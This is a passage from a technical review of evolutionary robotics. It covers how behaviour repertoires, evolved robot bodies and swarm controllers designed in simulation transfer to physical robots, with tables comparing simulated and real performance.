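where **r** and **s** list the measured and simulated scores of the tested gaits, **k** lists their similarities to *x*, and **K** contains their similarities to one another, so that two nearly identical trials do not count twice.

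The robot next tests the gait with the highest value of μ + κσ. The term κσ favours gaits whose predicted scores are uncertain. For the six-legged robot, κ was only 0.05, because most of the exploring had already happened in simulation. The robot stops testing when its best measured score is at least 90% of the highest prediction left in the repertoire, or after 20 trials.

In this example, the speeds are invented but ρ and κ come from the experiment. The robot has lost a leg. Gaits A and B both depend on that leg and are 0.25 apart in descriptor space, while C hardly uses it and is at a distance of 1 from both. Before any trial, the uncertainty is the same for all three, so the robot starts with A, the fastest in simulation. It measures a speed of 0.10 m/s instead of the simulated 0.40 m/s.

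| Gait | Simulated speed | Similarity to A | Prediction after testing A | Uncertainty | Prediction + 0.05 × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The best measured speed, 0.10 m/s, is far below 90% of 0.28 m/s, so the robot tests C. If the robot measures 0.27 m/s for C, no other prediction is now higher, and it stops after two trials without testing B.

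Unlike the transferability approach, this model takes into account whether the simulator's prediction was too high or too low. If the robot walks faster with a gait than the simulator predicted, the model raises its predictions for similar gaits. It also provides something like the confidence estimate that Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis want from simulators, although its uncertainty is the same for every gait until the robot's first trial.

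### Six-legged robot: speeds and number of trials

Cully and colleagues built eight repertoires and ran five experiments with each in each of six conditions, for a total of 240 experiments on the physical robot. They compared the results with those of a standard hand-designed gait that always keeps three legs on the ground. All speeds after adaptation are medians.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After trial and error (m/s) |
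|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot needed a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. In 90% of those experiments it took between 3 and 16 trials. Only two of the 240 experiments reached the limit of 20 trials.

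Tests on the undamaged robot show how much of the error came from the simulator itself. The robot needed a median of three trials and rarely fewer than two. One trial would have been enough if the gait with the highest simulated speed had come within 10% of its predicted speed. The best gaits in repertoires built with 20 million simulations reached 0.40 m/s in simulation, but the real robot reached 0.32 m/s, about 20% less. Cully and colleagues report this kind of loss but do not identify any gait as a simulator exploit.

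The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline after damage because it cannot adapt. T-Resilience is a better comparison, although its robot used a simpler gait controller and some different motors. Its median gaits walked at about 0.22 m/s with a middle leg missing and about 0.15 m/s with two legs missing, close to the results of the later method. The later method's greatest improvement was in adaptation time, which fell from 19 minutes to about one.

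### What the repertoire contributes

Cully and colleagues compared the method with five variants to find out which of its parts matter. They used simulation because physical tests would have taken months and repeatedly worn out or broken the robot. They tested the simulated robot with each leg missing in turn, and ran each variant 480 times.

| Method | Median speed after 17 trials (m/s) | After 150 trials (m/s) |
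|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choice from the repertoire | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian process on the repertoire, without the simulated scores | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient (local improvement) on the repertoire | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process on the 36 gait parameters | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient on the 36 gait parameters | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The repertoire matters more than the rule for choosing which gaits to test. Picking gaits from it at random and keeping the fastest gave about 80% of the full method's speed, while the searches without a repertoire found no working gait in 17 trials.

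However, the simulated "damaged robot" used the same physics as the repertoire, apart from the missing leg and some measurement noise, so the comparison contains no reality gap. The full method's advantage over random choice could be smaller on a real robot, where simulated scores are less reliable.

The team made one such comparison on hardware, using an eight-jointed arm that moved in a plane and had to drop a ball into a bin 10 cm wide. Each repertoire contained about 11,200 postures, one for each gripper position that MAP-Elites had reached. The team damaged the arm in 14 ways, by fixing joints at an angle or giving them a permanent offset, and tested each kind of damage with 15 repertoires. In 12 of the 14 conditions, the arm reached the bin every time, in a median of fewer than 11 trials (about 27 seconds). A Gaussian process that searched the joint angles directly succeeded significantly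 less often in all 14 conditions. In most of them, its median run had not reached the bin after about 30 trials.

### Why a false score usually costs only one trial

A false simulated score can affect which gait the robot tries next, but the robot finally keeps the gait with the highest measured speed. Testing a gait that exploits a simulator error therefore uses one trial, about eight seconds on the six-legged robot, and the result lowers the predictions for similar gaits. The stopping rule makes it hard for the search to leave such a gait untested. For example, if the best measured speed is 0.30 m/s and the model still predicts 0.40 m/s for some gait, the robot keeps testing.

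This protection requires that the repertoire also contain gaits that work. MAP-Elites keeps the highest simulated score in each cell, so an exploit displaces any working gait there. If one candidate in 1,000 were an exploit, as in the earlier illustration, and exploits were equally common in every cell, the repertoire would be nearly useless. With 40 million simulations for 13,000 cells, each cell would receive about 3,100 candidates, and only 5% of the cells would receive no exploits.

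Real exploits are probably less evenly spread, because a flaw in the simulator affects particular movements. A robot that leaps unrealistically high has its feet off the ground much of the time, so leaping gaits would take over cells with little ground contact but not affect many others. A diverse repertoire therefore helps, but only if the descriptor separates the affected movements from the rest.

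The experiments did not test the protection against extreme exploits. The best simulated speed was only a quarter higher than the speed the undamaged robot reached, so the repertoires apparently contained no behaviours in which the simulated robot "explodes" and flies off. The damage caused most of the large errors.

The measured speed can also be wrong. When the real robot flipped over, the mapping software sometimes reported that it had moved several metres. Cully and colleagues therefore counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. Two metres in five seconds is 0.4 m/s, about the speed of the best simulated gait, so the rule removes absurd readings but not smaller overestimates. T-Resilience is better protected against this error because any large disagreement with the simulator counts against a gait.

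### Damage outside the repertoire and descriptors that mislead

In the two hardest conditions, the arm reached the bin in only 60% and 80% of the runs because the repertoire lacked the postures that would have worked. Each cell held one posture for one gripper position, and MAP-Elites had preferred postures that bent all the joints by similar amounts. With some joints damaged, the arm needed a very different posture. Cully and colleagues attribute this gap in the repertoire to the simple descriptor, which recorded where the gripper ended up but not how the arm got there.

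*A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) argues that the method depends heavily on a precomputed repertoire, which may not cover every situation, and that the 13,000 gaits suit only one six-legged robot. The results from the arm support the first point. The second is true of any single repertoire, but the same algorithm also built one for the arm, and each robot design needs that computation only once.

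The choice of descriptor mattered little for the six-legged robot. In simulation, ten other descriptors, such as the energy used by each leg or the tilt of the body, led to speeds within 17% of those reached with the original descriptor after 17 trials. A descriptor made of six numbers picked at random from 63 candidates gave gaits about 4% slower. A repertoire based on body tilt also gave similar results on the physical robot in two conditions. A six-legged robot can move forward in many ways, so almost any varied collection of good gaits includes some that don't rely on a given leg.

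These tests also involved damage rather than extreme exploits. Suppose an exploit has a simulated speed of 1.0 m/s and a real speed of zero, and a gait 0.25 away from it walks at 0.30 m/s both in simulation and in reality. The model expects similar gaits to have similar errors, so it subtracts 0.75 from the second gait's simulated speed and predicts −0.45 m/s. The robot will probably never try that gait. An exploit with a larger false score can prevent the robot from trying more of the good gaits nearby.

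### Trials that are unsafe or need a reset

A gait that fails in simulation does no damage, but on the robot it can cause a fall or break another part. In the arm experiments, the direct search of joint angles often made the arm hit itself, and hundreds of these collisions could have worn out its gearboxes. The team therefore screened those trials in a simulator that included the damage. The repertoire needed no screening because it held only postures in which the simulated, intact arm did not touch itself. Collisions were therefore much less likely, though still possible once the arm was damaged.

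The 2015 method also treats every trial as a separate test from a comparable starting point. A robot alone in a collapsed building cannot return to its starting point after each trial, and it should not test a fast forward gait when it faces a wall. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) changed the method so that the robot learns while it carries out its task.

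The repertoire contains short actions that take an intact robot to different positions. Gaussian processes learn how far, and in which direction, each action moves the damaged robot. A planner then simulates many sequences of actions from the robot's current position, accounting for uncertainty in the predictions, and chooses one that should reach the target without hitting an obstacle. The robot carries out only the first action, for about three seconds, before the software updates its predictions and plans again.

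A simulated test of this method used a wheeled robot whose right wheel turned at half the commanded speed. In each of 50 runs, the robot had to reach 30 targets in an arena with an obstacle. It needed a median of about 22 actions per target, compared with 32 without learning and 26 when it learned and planned over all possible wheel speeds instead of a repertoire.

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues also report that a damaged physical six-legged robot recovered most of its ability to walk and reached its targets without human help. However, it had advantages that a robot in a real disaster would lack. An external motion capture system tracked its position, its planner had the position of every obstacle, and planning could take up to a minute between actions of a few seconds.

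Researchers are still working on how to choose safe trials. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* describes work up to 2026 that uses simulated behaviour to set safety limits before the robot tries anything, though these limits hold only under stated assumptions. Other researchers have varied the size of the repertoire, chosen among several repertoires made for different situations, or arranged behaviours in layers. The paper's own method predicts how a gait will behave when the robot repeats it, then measures the finally chosen gait in a separate run to guard against a gait that won because of one lucky measurement.

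### Repertoires learned without a simulator

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* presents URSA, a method that in 2025 learned a repertoire of behaviours directly on a legged robot, without a simulator. After the robot was damaged, URSA used Intelligent Trial and Error to choose from that repertoire. The stored behaviours cannot depend on a simulator's false physics, but learning them requires the physical trials that simulation avoids.

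On the real robot, URSA did better than DayDreamer, which trains a controller in a learned model of the world, in every damage condition except failures of the back right leg. It also did better than DOMiNiC, which keeps only nearly optimal skills, when an upper leg joint was damaged, but DOMiNiC did better with more severe damage, such as the failure of a whole leg. The physical comparison used two independent runs, too few to rank the methods with confidence.

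*Nine Trials to Recover*, a 2026 benchmark, allows no repertoire. Each method gets nine complete trials to adapt a soft robot with an unfamiliar body and a newly failed actuator. Each body's score is the worse of its results under two patterns of damage, so a method cannot do well by handling only the easier one. Designers of repertoires can use the benchmark to check whether stored behaviours help a robot recover more than it would in nine trials without them.

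## Robot bodies evolved in simulation and then built

A behavioural repertoire or self-model applies to only one robot design. When evolution changes the body as well as the controller, each candidate is a different machine. A simulator adjusted to one body may be inaccurate for the next, which may touch the floor with different parts or distribute its weight differently. Building the selected design also introduces errors. Real parts may be heavier than simulated ones, joints may have some play, and feet may grip the floor less well.

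A new body usually needs a new controller. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that design bodies and controllers together, notes that even a minor change to the body can make a learned controller useless. Researchers therefore typically train a controller from scratch for each body, and the body's score depends on how long they train the controller. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, found that stopping training early favours bodies that learn quickly over bodies that would eventually perform better. In one comparison of two simulated soft robots, the body that was ahead after 1,000 rounds of training was well behind after 3,000. Even a simulator with perfect physics can thus rank two bodies wrongly if training stops too early.

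### Lego structures with a margin of safety

Some of the first evolved designs to be built were static Lego structures. Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack evolved them in simulation in the 1990s, with a margin of safety to allow for the simulator's errors. Lipson and Pollack (2000) mention in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* that the team had to assemble these structures by hand.

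A margin is useful because evolution pushes a design towards whatever limit the simulator sets. As an invented example, suppose that real joints between bricks fail at an average load of 100, with a standard deviation of 8, and that longer structures score higher. If the simulator allows a load of 100, evolution will tend to produce structures whose joints carry almost exactly that, and a structure with ten such joints has only a 0.1% (0.5¹⁰) chance of standing. If the simulator allows only 80, the structure will be shorter, but each joint has a 0.6% chance of failing and the structure has a 94% chance of standing.

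This works because assuming weak joints is always cautious for a structure that has to stand. For a moving robot, the cautious assumption is often unclear. Assuming low friction is cautious for a robot that pushes itself along with one foot, but optimistic for one that drags its body, because a rougher floor would hold it back.

### Three printed machines

Lipson and Pollack went on to evolve machines that crawl, and printed three of them. A list of numbers described each robot. It had four kinds of entry:

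- points in space, each with three coordinates;
- bars, each of which joined two points and had a length and a stiffness;
- neurons, each with a threshold and a set of connection strengths;
- actuators, each of which let one neuron change the length of one bar.

The robots had no sensors, so their controllers could not notice or correct a slip.

Evolution started with 200 robots that had no bars or neurons. Mutations altered bar lengths and connection strengths, added or removed small parts, split bars in two, and attached neurons to bars. Fitness was how far the robot's centre of mass ended from its starting position after 12 cycles of its controller. Several tens of generations typically passed before any robot moved. A run took 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 evaluations.

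The simulator treated movement as a series of stable positions. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, a review of similar projects, lists the simulator's method as energy minimization, which means that the program repeatedly calculated where the structure would settle. Such a simulation leaves out momentum, so robots could not evolve to gain distance from badly simulated leaps. Lipson and Pollack chose this slow kind of movement partly because it is easier to transfer reliably to a physical robot, but the simulator still had to model friction.

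Another program turned the winning points and lines into solid bars, ball joints and motor mounts, using standard parts the team had designed in advance. A 3D printer then made each body in one piece, with the balls already inside their sockets, in 12 to 22 hours. A person only had to snap in the motors.

| Machine | Distance in simulation | Real distance, adjusted for size | Real distance as measured | Loss after adjustment | Reason given |
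|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | 35 cm | Under 1% | None needed |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 18 cm | 62% | Limbs slipped on the floor |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 15 cm | 73% | Limbs slipped on the floor |

The adjustment was necessary because the printed machines were smaller than the simulated ones. It adds more than half to the pusher's measured distance.

All three machines crawled the same way as in simulation, so the transfers succeeded by Jakobi's standard. But the tetrahedron, which ranked last in simulation, went farthest in reality. Machines with higher simulated scores also lost more performance when built, as we would expect if selection had favoured designs that benefited from the simulator's errors, although three machines are too few to establish a pattern.

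Lipson and Pollack concluded that their friction model was unrealistic. The pusher moves by pressing an actuator down onto the floor, so too much simulated grip would directly increase its score. Evolution may therefore have exploited the friction model to some extent. But the real pusher still moved by the same mechanism, so the behaviour did transfer, with a large loss of performance. Lipson and Pollack give one distance per machine and do not report the number of trials.

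### Modular robots that mostly scored lower

*Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* (Lan, De Carlo and colleagues, 2020) reports many more physical trials. The robots consist of printed bricks, motorized joints and a core that holds a small computer and a battery. The study used a fixed set of nine bodies to imitate a full evolutionary run. The set included "spider" and "gecko" shapes and "babies" made by recombining or mutating those shapes.

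Each robot had to move in one of five directions. Two algorithms, one of them evolutionary, searched for controllers in simulation. The team then built three robots, a spider, a gecko and a baby, and tested the three best controllers for each direction on each robot. Each of these 45 controllers ran three times, for a minute each time, giving 135 physical runs. The tests took about two weeks because of assembly, calibration, software errors and broken motors.

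Only three of the 45 controllers averaged a higher score on the robot than in simulation. The robots still largely followed their target directions, so most of the loss came from doing the task less well, not from failing at it. Each algorithm had selected the best of 15,000 controllers for each robot and direction. That selection would make most of the chosen controllers score lower in reality even if the simulator's errors were as likely to raise scores as to lower them.

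Lan and colleagues list several possible manufacturing causes. The joints had some play, the parts' weights differed from the simulated ones, and motors of the same type varied in quality. Because people assembled the robots by hand, a leg could end up a millimetre off the floor and slide instead of pushing. The real floor also made some parts slide and others stick, and the robots slowed down as their batteries drained. Small errors in the starting direction could raise or lower a score, which may explain the three exceptions. The team did not measure how much each cause contributed.

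### Wheels and legs on the same floor

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project evolved bodies that could have wheels, legs or both. *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics* (Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues, 2024) compared six of these robots with their simulated versions. The robots had to explore an arena of 64 floor tiles, and fitness was the proportion of tiles they visited.

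In simulation, all six robots scored between 0.21 and 0.28. On the real floor, the robots with legs did better on average than those with wheels. The wheels caught on the edges of the tiles in much the same way each time. The legged robots handled the edges better, but their results varied more between tests. The tile edges therefore had very different effects on robots that had scored almost equally in simulation.

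The team next tried 100 slightly altered controllers on each robot and tested the best one ten more times. All six robots improved, and those with wheels appeared to improve most. Selecting robots before this learning probably favours legs, while selecting them afterwards is more likely to favour wheels. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that each new body needs its own period of learning on hardware.

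These results also show a difficulty in applying the transferability approach to bodies. A rolling robot and a walking one can have nearly the same behaviour descriptors, such as distance covered, even though one of them will get stuck. The descriptors would have to include features of the body or how it touches the floor.

Buchanan and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which researchers evolved robots, built the best ones, used them to correct the simulator's constraints by hand, and then evolved robots again. The second set of robots matched its simulated behaviour better than the first.

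### Soft robots and flapping wings

Researchers have to build many bodies to find out which ones transfer well, and this is expensive. Song and colleagues kept their soft robots in simulation because making them would have cost too much. Hiller and Lipson extended automatic design and manufacture to soft robots in 2012. In *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019), Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues wrote that there was still little or no research on how the reality gap depends on the body. They therefore developed a cheap, modular construction kit for simple soft robots that move, and they report using it to transfer about ten times as many designs from simulation to reality as any other method had.

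In *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019) used automated design in simulation to produce flapping wings with features borrowed from animals, then built a selection that differed in complexity. The reality gap neither steadily grew nor steadily shrank as the wings became more complex. One might expect it to grow, because there is less to simulate incorrectly in a simple body. Rosser and colleagues suggest that certain details of a wing narrow the gap more than others.

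An added part can narrow the reality gap if it prevents something that the simulator models badly. For example, a stiffening rib in a wing is one more part to model, but it may stop the wing from twisting in a way that the simulator cannot predict. A penalty for complexity would make evolution less likely to add the rib.

The gap also varies between bodies designed by a method other than evolution. *Soft Robots Learn to Crawl* (2022) used reinforcement learning to design soft robots together with their gaits. The resulting designs beat an expert's design and transferred to hardware without further training, but errors made some of them perform worse after transfer.

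### Rejecting designs that cannot be built

A search that changes a robot's body can select a design that nobody can build, such as one with a leg too thin to support the robot. Such a design exploits the simulator, because its high score depends on the simulator allowing an impossible object. This problem does not arise when the search changes only the controller of an existing robot.

Lipson and Pollack largely avoided this problem by evolving only bars, joints and actuators for which they had a printable version. Collins and Howard (2018), in *Towards the Targeted Environment-Specific Evolution of Robot Components*, allowed much freer shapes but evolved only the lower legs of an existing six-legged robot. Before simulating a leg, their software applied estimated forces to it and rejected it if it broke apart between top and bottom. The simulator then used the same kind of file as a 3D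 printer, so no later conversion could change the shape. They chose a very detailed simulator with models of soil, gravel and water. Ten runs took between 7 hours and 9.4 days on a computing cluster, depending on the terrain. The experiments were simulated, so they do not show how much the extra detail helps a real leg.

A machine may still fail to assemble a robot that passes such checks. In the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, two 3D printers and a robotic arm made the robots. Printing a body took about four hours on average, and the printer then took about 25 minutes to cool. Assembly took three to six minutes but succeeded in only 11 of 20 attempts. Four failures involved gripping, three involved cables, and the other two had separate causes. The arm had no camera, so it could not detect a part that someone had misplaced.

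Buchanan and colleagues expect such a system to produce about ten robots a week. At that rate, building 60,000 bodies, one for each evaluation in the QuadraTot search, would take 115 years, so researchers can build only a few of the many designs. In each round, the project evolved 500 bodies in simulation and built five, chosen for high fitness and for how much they differed from one another. The physical results then determined which bodies started the next round in simulation. The real scores of both the best and the worst robots tended to rise from round to round, although the average fell after the second. The result is preliminary because the project built only 20 robots.

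### How the manipulators of 2026 were designed

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, evolved object-handling robots without deciding in advance that they should have fingers or a palm. Each body has a central piece, up to five appendages and up to 25 joints. They evolved designs for six tasks: rotating an object, picking one up, flipping a cube, holding a hammer, hanging from a bar, and pulling a cube out of a pipe.

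Evolution changed the body's shape indirectly, by altering a genotype of 32 numbers that a neural network translates into a body one part at a time. The team trained this network on two million random bodies to give similar bodies similar genotypes, so a small change to the numbers usually produces a small change in the body. Without this similarity requirement in the training, evolution found significantly worse designs.

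The search repeats the following steps:

1. The algorithm draws 32 genotypes, and the network turns each one into a body.
2. Software places a motor at every joint and rejects the design if the motors do not fit. It then makes room for brackets, screws and cables.
3. The software moves each joint through its range and removes any material that would collide. It stops before a part becomes too small or breaks into pieces, and the safe range becomes the joint's limit.
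4. The software adds the masses of the motors and brackets, then saves the body both as a simulation model and as parts for a 3D printer.
5. A search looks for a starting pose in which the robot is close to the object without touching itself. If there is none, the software rejects the design.
6. Reinforcement learning trains a new controller for the body in simulation, and a final test gives the fitness.
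7. The algorithm shifts its search towards the genotypes with the highest fitness.

Rejected designs score higher the further they get through the checks. A body that the software cannot construct scores −1,000, one whose motors do not fit scores −950, and one without a starting pose scores −900. A body that drops the object before training begins scores −850. If all rejected designs had the same score, a search that began among unbuildable bodies would have no basis for favoring one over another.

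These checks also bring the simulated body closer to the printed one, because the simulator includes the real machine's cavities, joint limits and motor masses. But they test only whether the machine can be built, not whether the simulator correctly models friction or how an object moves when two appendages push it.

### Preparing the controllers for real objects

During evolution, the controllers received the position of the object, which the physical robots could not measure. After evolution, the team therefore trained a second controller for each design it built. This controller received only the joint positions and previous commands, and learned to imitate the first.

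The team then trained it further with domain randomization. The amount of variation started at zero and increased each time the controller had adapted. At full strength, the ranges included:

| Feature | Variation in simulation |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient of the object | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| Mass of the object | 10% lighter to 10% heavier |
| Starting position of the object | Up to 5 mm off |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 2 steps, or up to 67 milliseconds |
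| Error in measured joint positions | Up to 0.02 radians, or about 1 degree |
| Stiffness of the joints | 2.8 to 3.1 N m per radian |

The list covers the object, the sensors and the motors, but not the shape or mass of the printed parts. A body printed slightly heavy or crooked would therefore differ from every simulated version.

Randomization began only after the body had evolved, so the controller could learn to tolerate the simulator's errors, but a body that depended on those errors could not be replaced. Randomizing during evolution would have let selection remove such bodies, but every candidate body would have needed the more difficult training.

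### From simulated to real performance

The team built five designs: two for rotating objects and one each for picking, hanging and retrieving. All the controllers ran on the robots without further training.

| Design | Result in simulation | Result on the physical robot | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fingered rotator | 3.66 radians per second | 1.39 radians per second on 15 objects | Two for speed and three for duration per object |
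| Four-fingered rotator | No speed given after the final training | 1.78 radians per second on five cubes; also turned an orange; failed with nine objects | Same as above |
| Picker | Held objects 99% of the time | Succeeded in 80% of attempts with 24 objects | Ten per object |
| Hanger | Held on for the full time in 99.9% of episodes | Hung from a bar with a 500 g load | Not given |
| Retriever | Succeeded in every episode | Pulled a cube out of a pipe | Not given |

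The two-fingered rotator, which also has a short third appendage that it does not use, took about 1.7 seconds per turn in simulation and 4.5 seconds in reality, making it 62% slower. It still turned all 15 objects and kept 11 of them turning for the full 30 seconds. The best design from an earlier study by Fay and colleagues took about 1.9 seconds per turn in simulation and 8.5 seconds in reality, a 78% loss of speed. The new robot was almost twice as fast on real objects, though only slightly faster in simulation.

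Guo and colleagues also used the same method to train the LEAP Hand, a robot hand modelled on the human one. It turned objects at 2.09 radians per second in simulation but could turn hardly any of the 15 real test objects. A second controller, trained only on a cube, turned seven of them at an average of 0.51 radians per second. The comparison favours the evolved body, but the result also depends on the controllers, and a different training method might have suited the LEAP Hand better.

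The simulated and physical speeds were measured on different objects. The robots trained on 16 objects in simulation and were then tested on 15 new physical ones, which weighed from 16 to 687 g and included fruit, jars and a can. Part of the drop from 3.66 to 1.39 radians per second may therefore come from unfamiliar shapes rather than errors in the simulator. Shape mattered, since the two-fingered robot averaged about 1.8 radians per second on the five cubes and about 1.2 on everything else. But even on the cubes it reached only half its simulated speed. Simulating the same 15 objects would have separated the two effects.

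The four-fingered robot turned cubes as fast as the other rotator did, and it turned an orange at 0.9 radians per second, but it could not keep any of the other nine objects turning. Its controller may have learned movements that suit only a few shapes, or the simulator may have modeled inaccurately how its four appendages grip rounder or longer objects. Guo and colleagues do not report which, so the failure is not evidence of a simulator exploit.

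The two figures for picking also come from different tests. In simulation, the robot had to hold an object for a minute while a steadily growing force pulled it in changing directions. In reality, it only had to lift the object off a table and keep hold of it, but the objects were new and the controller no longer received their positions. The robot picked up cubes in 46 of 50 attempts, but picked up a toy ball and an avocado only half the time. It never lifted the heaviest object, a 687 g salt container. The drop from 99% to 80% therefore doesn't measure the reality gap, although the design did work on most of the objects.

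The hanger's physical test was easier than its simulated one, because the real bar stayed still while the simulated bar twisted back and forth.

### What building only the winners hides

Guo and colleagues ran evolution five times for rotation and built two of the resulting designs. They did not build the winners for flipping a cube and holding a hammer, or a design that evolved for several tasks at once. Building only a few designs is reasonable when time is limited, but it leaves open how the designs' ranking in simulation compares with their ranking in reality. Among Lipson and Pollack's three machines, the one with the lowest simulated score did best in reality. A rotator that evolution discarded may likewise turn real objects faster than either of the two that Guo's team built.

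Comparing winners with a human-designed hand also does not show how much evolution improved real performance. If simulated speed doubled between an early generation and the last, real speed might have doubled too, or it might have stayed the same while evolution adapted the body to the simulator's friction. To find out, researchers would have to build a few early designs and train their controllers the same way.

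A design that the simulator underrates is never built. Researchers could find such designs by building some robots with middling simulated scores, which would be practical with a cheap kit like that of Kriegman and colleagues. Each extra design costs much more for a manipulator with many motors and its own printed parts, but even three or four would give a first indication of whether robots with better simulated scores perform better.

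## Experiments that compare design methods on the same robots

A design method that scores higher than another in simulation can do worse on real robots, just as an individual design can. Most papers introduce one method and report that its controllers worked on a robot. This shows that the method can succeed, but another method might have done better, and almost any method might succeed if the task is easy. Francesca and Birattari (2016), in *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, found that few papers on new methods for designing swarms compared them with earlier ones. A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate without a central controller, each reacting to what it senses nearby.

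### Ten boats and no rival method

In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015) successfully transferred controllers from simulation to real robots. They built ten boats, each 60 cm long and costing about €300, and evolved neural networks to steer them. Each boat found its position by GPS and broadcast it to its neighbours. For the simulator, the team measured how one boat moved at different motor settings and fitted a simple motion model, without simulating fluid dynamics. They added sensor errors and water currents, and varied the number of boats and their starting positions from trial to trial.

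The team ran evolution ten times for each of four tasks, then tested the best controllers with eight boats in a partly enclosed stretch of water in Lisbon.

| Task | Result in simulation | Result on the water | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to a series of waypoints | Stayed about 10 m from each waypoint after arriving | About the same | One four-minute run for each of three controllers |
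| Spread out to 20 m from the nearest neighbour | Average error of about 1 m for all three controllers | About 2 m for the best, considerably more for the others | Three runs for each of three controllers |
| Gather in one cluster | Depended strongly on starting positions | One controller did better, one worse and one about the same | Three runs for each of three controllers |
| Patrol an area of 10,000 m² | Lower coverage than on the water | Significantly higher coverage | One controller in areas of three shapes |

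The boats drifted at 0.2 m/s on average, twice as fast as in simulation, and still did the tasks. They covered more area than in simulation because some of the real boats were faster. In the spreading task, the boats held their positions by circling slowly. The real circles were larger, so the boats strayed, and three controllers that had looked equally good in simulation produced clearly different results. Duarte and colleagues don't report any controller exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

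No other design method was tested on these boats, so the experiment does not show how much of the success was due to the method. The conditions were also favourable in that the simulator hardly needed to predict the effects of contact between boats, because the fitness function penalized boats that came within 3 m of each other.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

*AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) sets out rules for comparing design methods. All methods must design for the same robot, with the same sensors and motors available to the controller. They must use the same simulator, the same measure of performance and a similar amount of design time. Every method's controllers must then run on the physical robots. The earlier comparison of five methods on one quadruped met most of these conditions but covered only one task.

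Because the choice of tasks can also favour a method, five doctoral researchers each defined a task without being told which methods the study would compare. The team ran the physical tests in random order, so that draining batteries would not affect one method more than another. An overhead camera tracked the robots, and software calculated the scores.

Scores from physical robots may not be comparable if they were measured in different periods. For a second study, the team retested its old controllers because the robots, batteries and lamps had worn and the arena had moved.

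### Pre-made modules against neural networks and people

The robots were 20 e-pucks, the small two-wheeled robots of the transferability experiments, in a twelve-sided arena about 2.5 m across. Francesca and colleagues compared four ways of designing their controllers:

- EvoStick evolves a neural network that connects 24 sensor inputs directly to the two wheels. The network has 50 adjustable weights.
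- AutoMoDe-Vanilla assembles a controller from twelve modules. Six are behaviours, such as exploring, stopping, or moving towards a light or other robots. The other six are conditions for changing behaviour, such as reaching a black patch of floor. A controller has at most four behaviours, each with up to four conditions for leaving it.
- A person assembles the same modules by hand.
- A person writes any program they like.

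The two automatic methods had 200,000 simulations per task, which took about 2 hours and 20 minutes on a computing cluster. The human designers had four hours per task and could watch the simulated robots but not test on real ones. Each method produced one controller per task, which ran ten times on the physical swarm.

| Task | Result on the robots | Loss after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with one open side | Both modular methods did better than EvoStick and free programming | EvoStick failed to transfer; free programming lost much less |
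| Form a connected network over a large area | EvoStick and the person using modules did best | Vanilla and free programming transferred poorly |
| Spread out but avoid black areas | All four were within a few centimetres of one another | Small for all |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | EvoStick was significantly worse than the others and failed completely in four of ten runs | EvoStick visibly failed to transfer |
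| Gather on a black circle near a light | Vanilla did slightly better than both people and significantly better than EvoStick | Largest for EvoStick, then free programming |

Across the five tasks, people using modules did best and Vanilla came second. Both did significantly better than EvoStick and people programming without restrictions. The researchers had expected people to do better without restrictions than with modules. The results also show that the reality gap affects handwritten programs if their authors test them only in simulation.

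People did better than Vanilla with the same modules, so Francesca and colleagues blamed Vanilla's search algorithm. They created Chocolate by replacing that algorithm with a stronger one, which concentrates later candidates around the best earlier ones. In the second study, Chocolate did significantly better than both Vanilla and the people using modules. The two studies included 350 runs of the physical swarm.

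With only one controller per method and task, a single lucky or unlucky design could affect a result considerably. On each task, different people used modules and programmed freely, so skill may explain part of the difference in their results. Chocolate also had an advantage because the team developed it after seeing Vanilla's results on the same five tasks.

### Nine neuroevolution methods and a random walk

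EvoStick is a basic evolutionary method, so its poor results might have come from a weak algorithm. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (2021), Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues tested this by comparing EvoStick with eight variants of three more advanced algorithms for evolving neural networks. Two of these algorithms, CMA-ES and xNES, learn which combinations of weights to change together. The third, NEAT, evolves the network's connections as well as its weights, and had produced the controllers for the boats.

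Chocolate served as one baseline. The other was a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on. The five tasks were typical of swarm research:

| Task | Score | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Gather on one of two black areas | Robots in the area that holds more of them, added up over time | 180 s |
| Go to a black area at the other end of the arena | Robots there at the end | 120 s |
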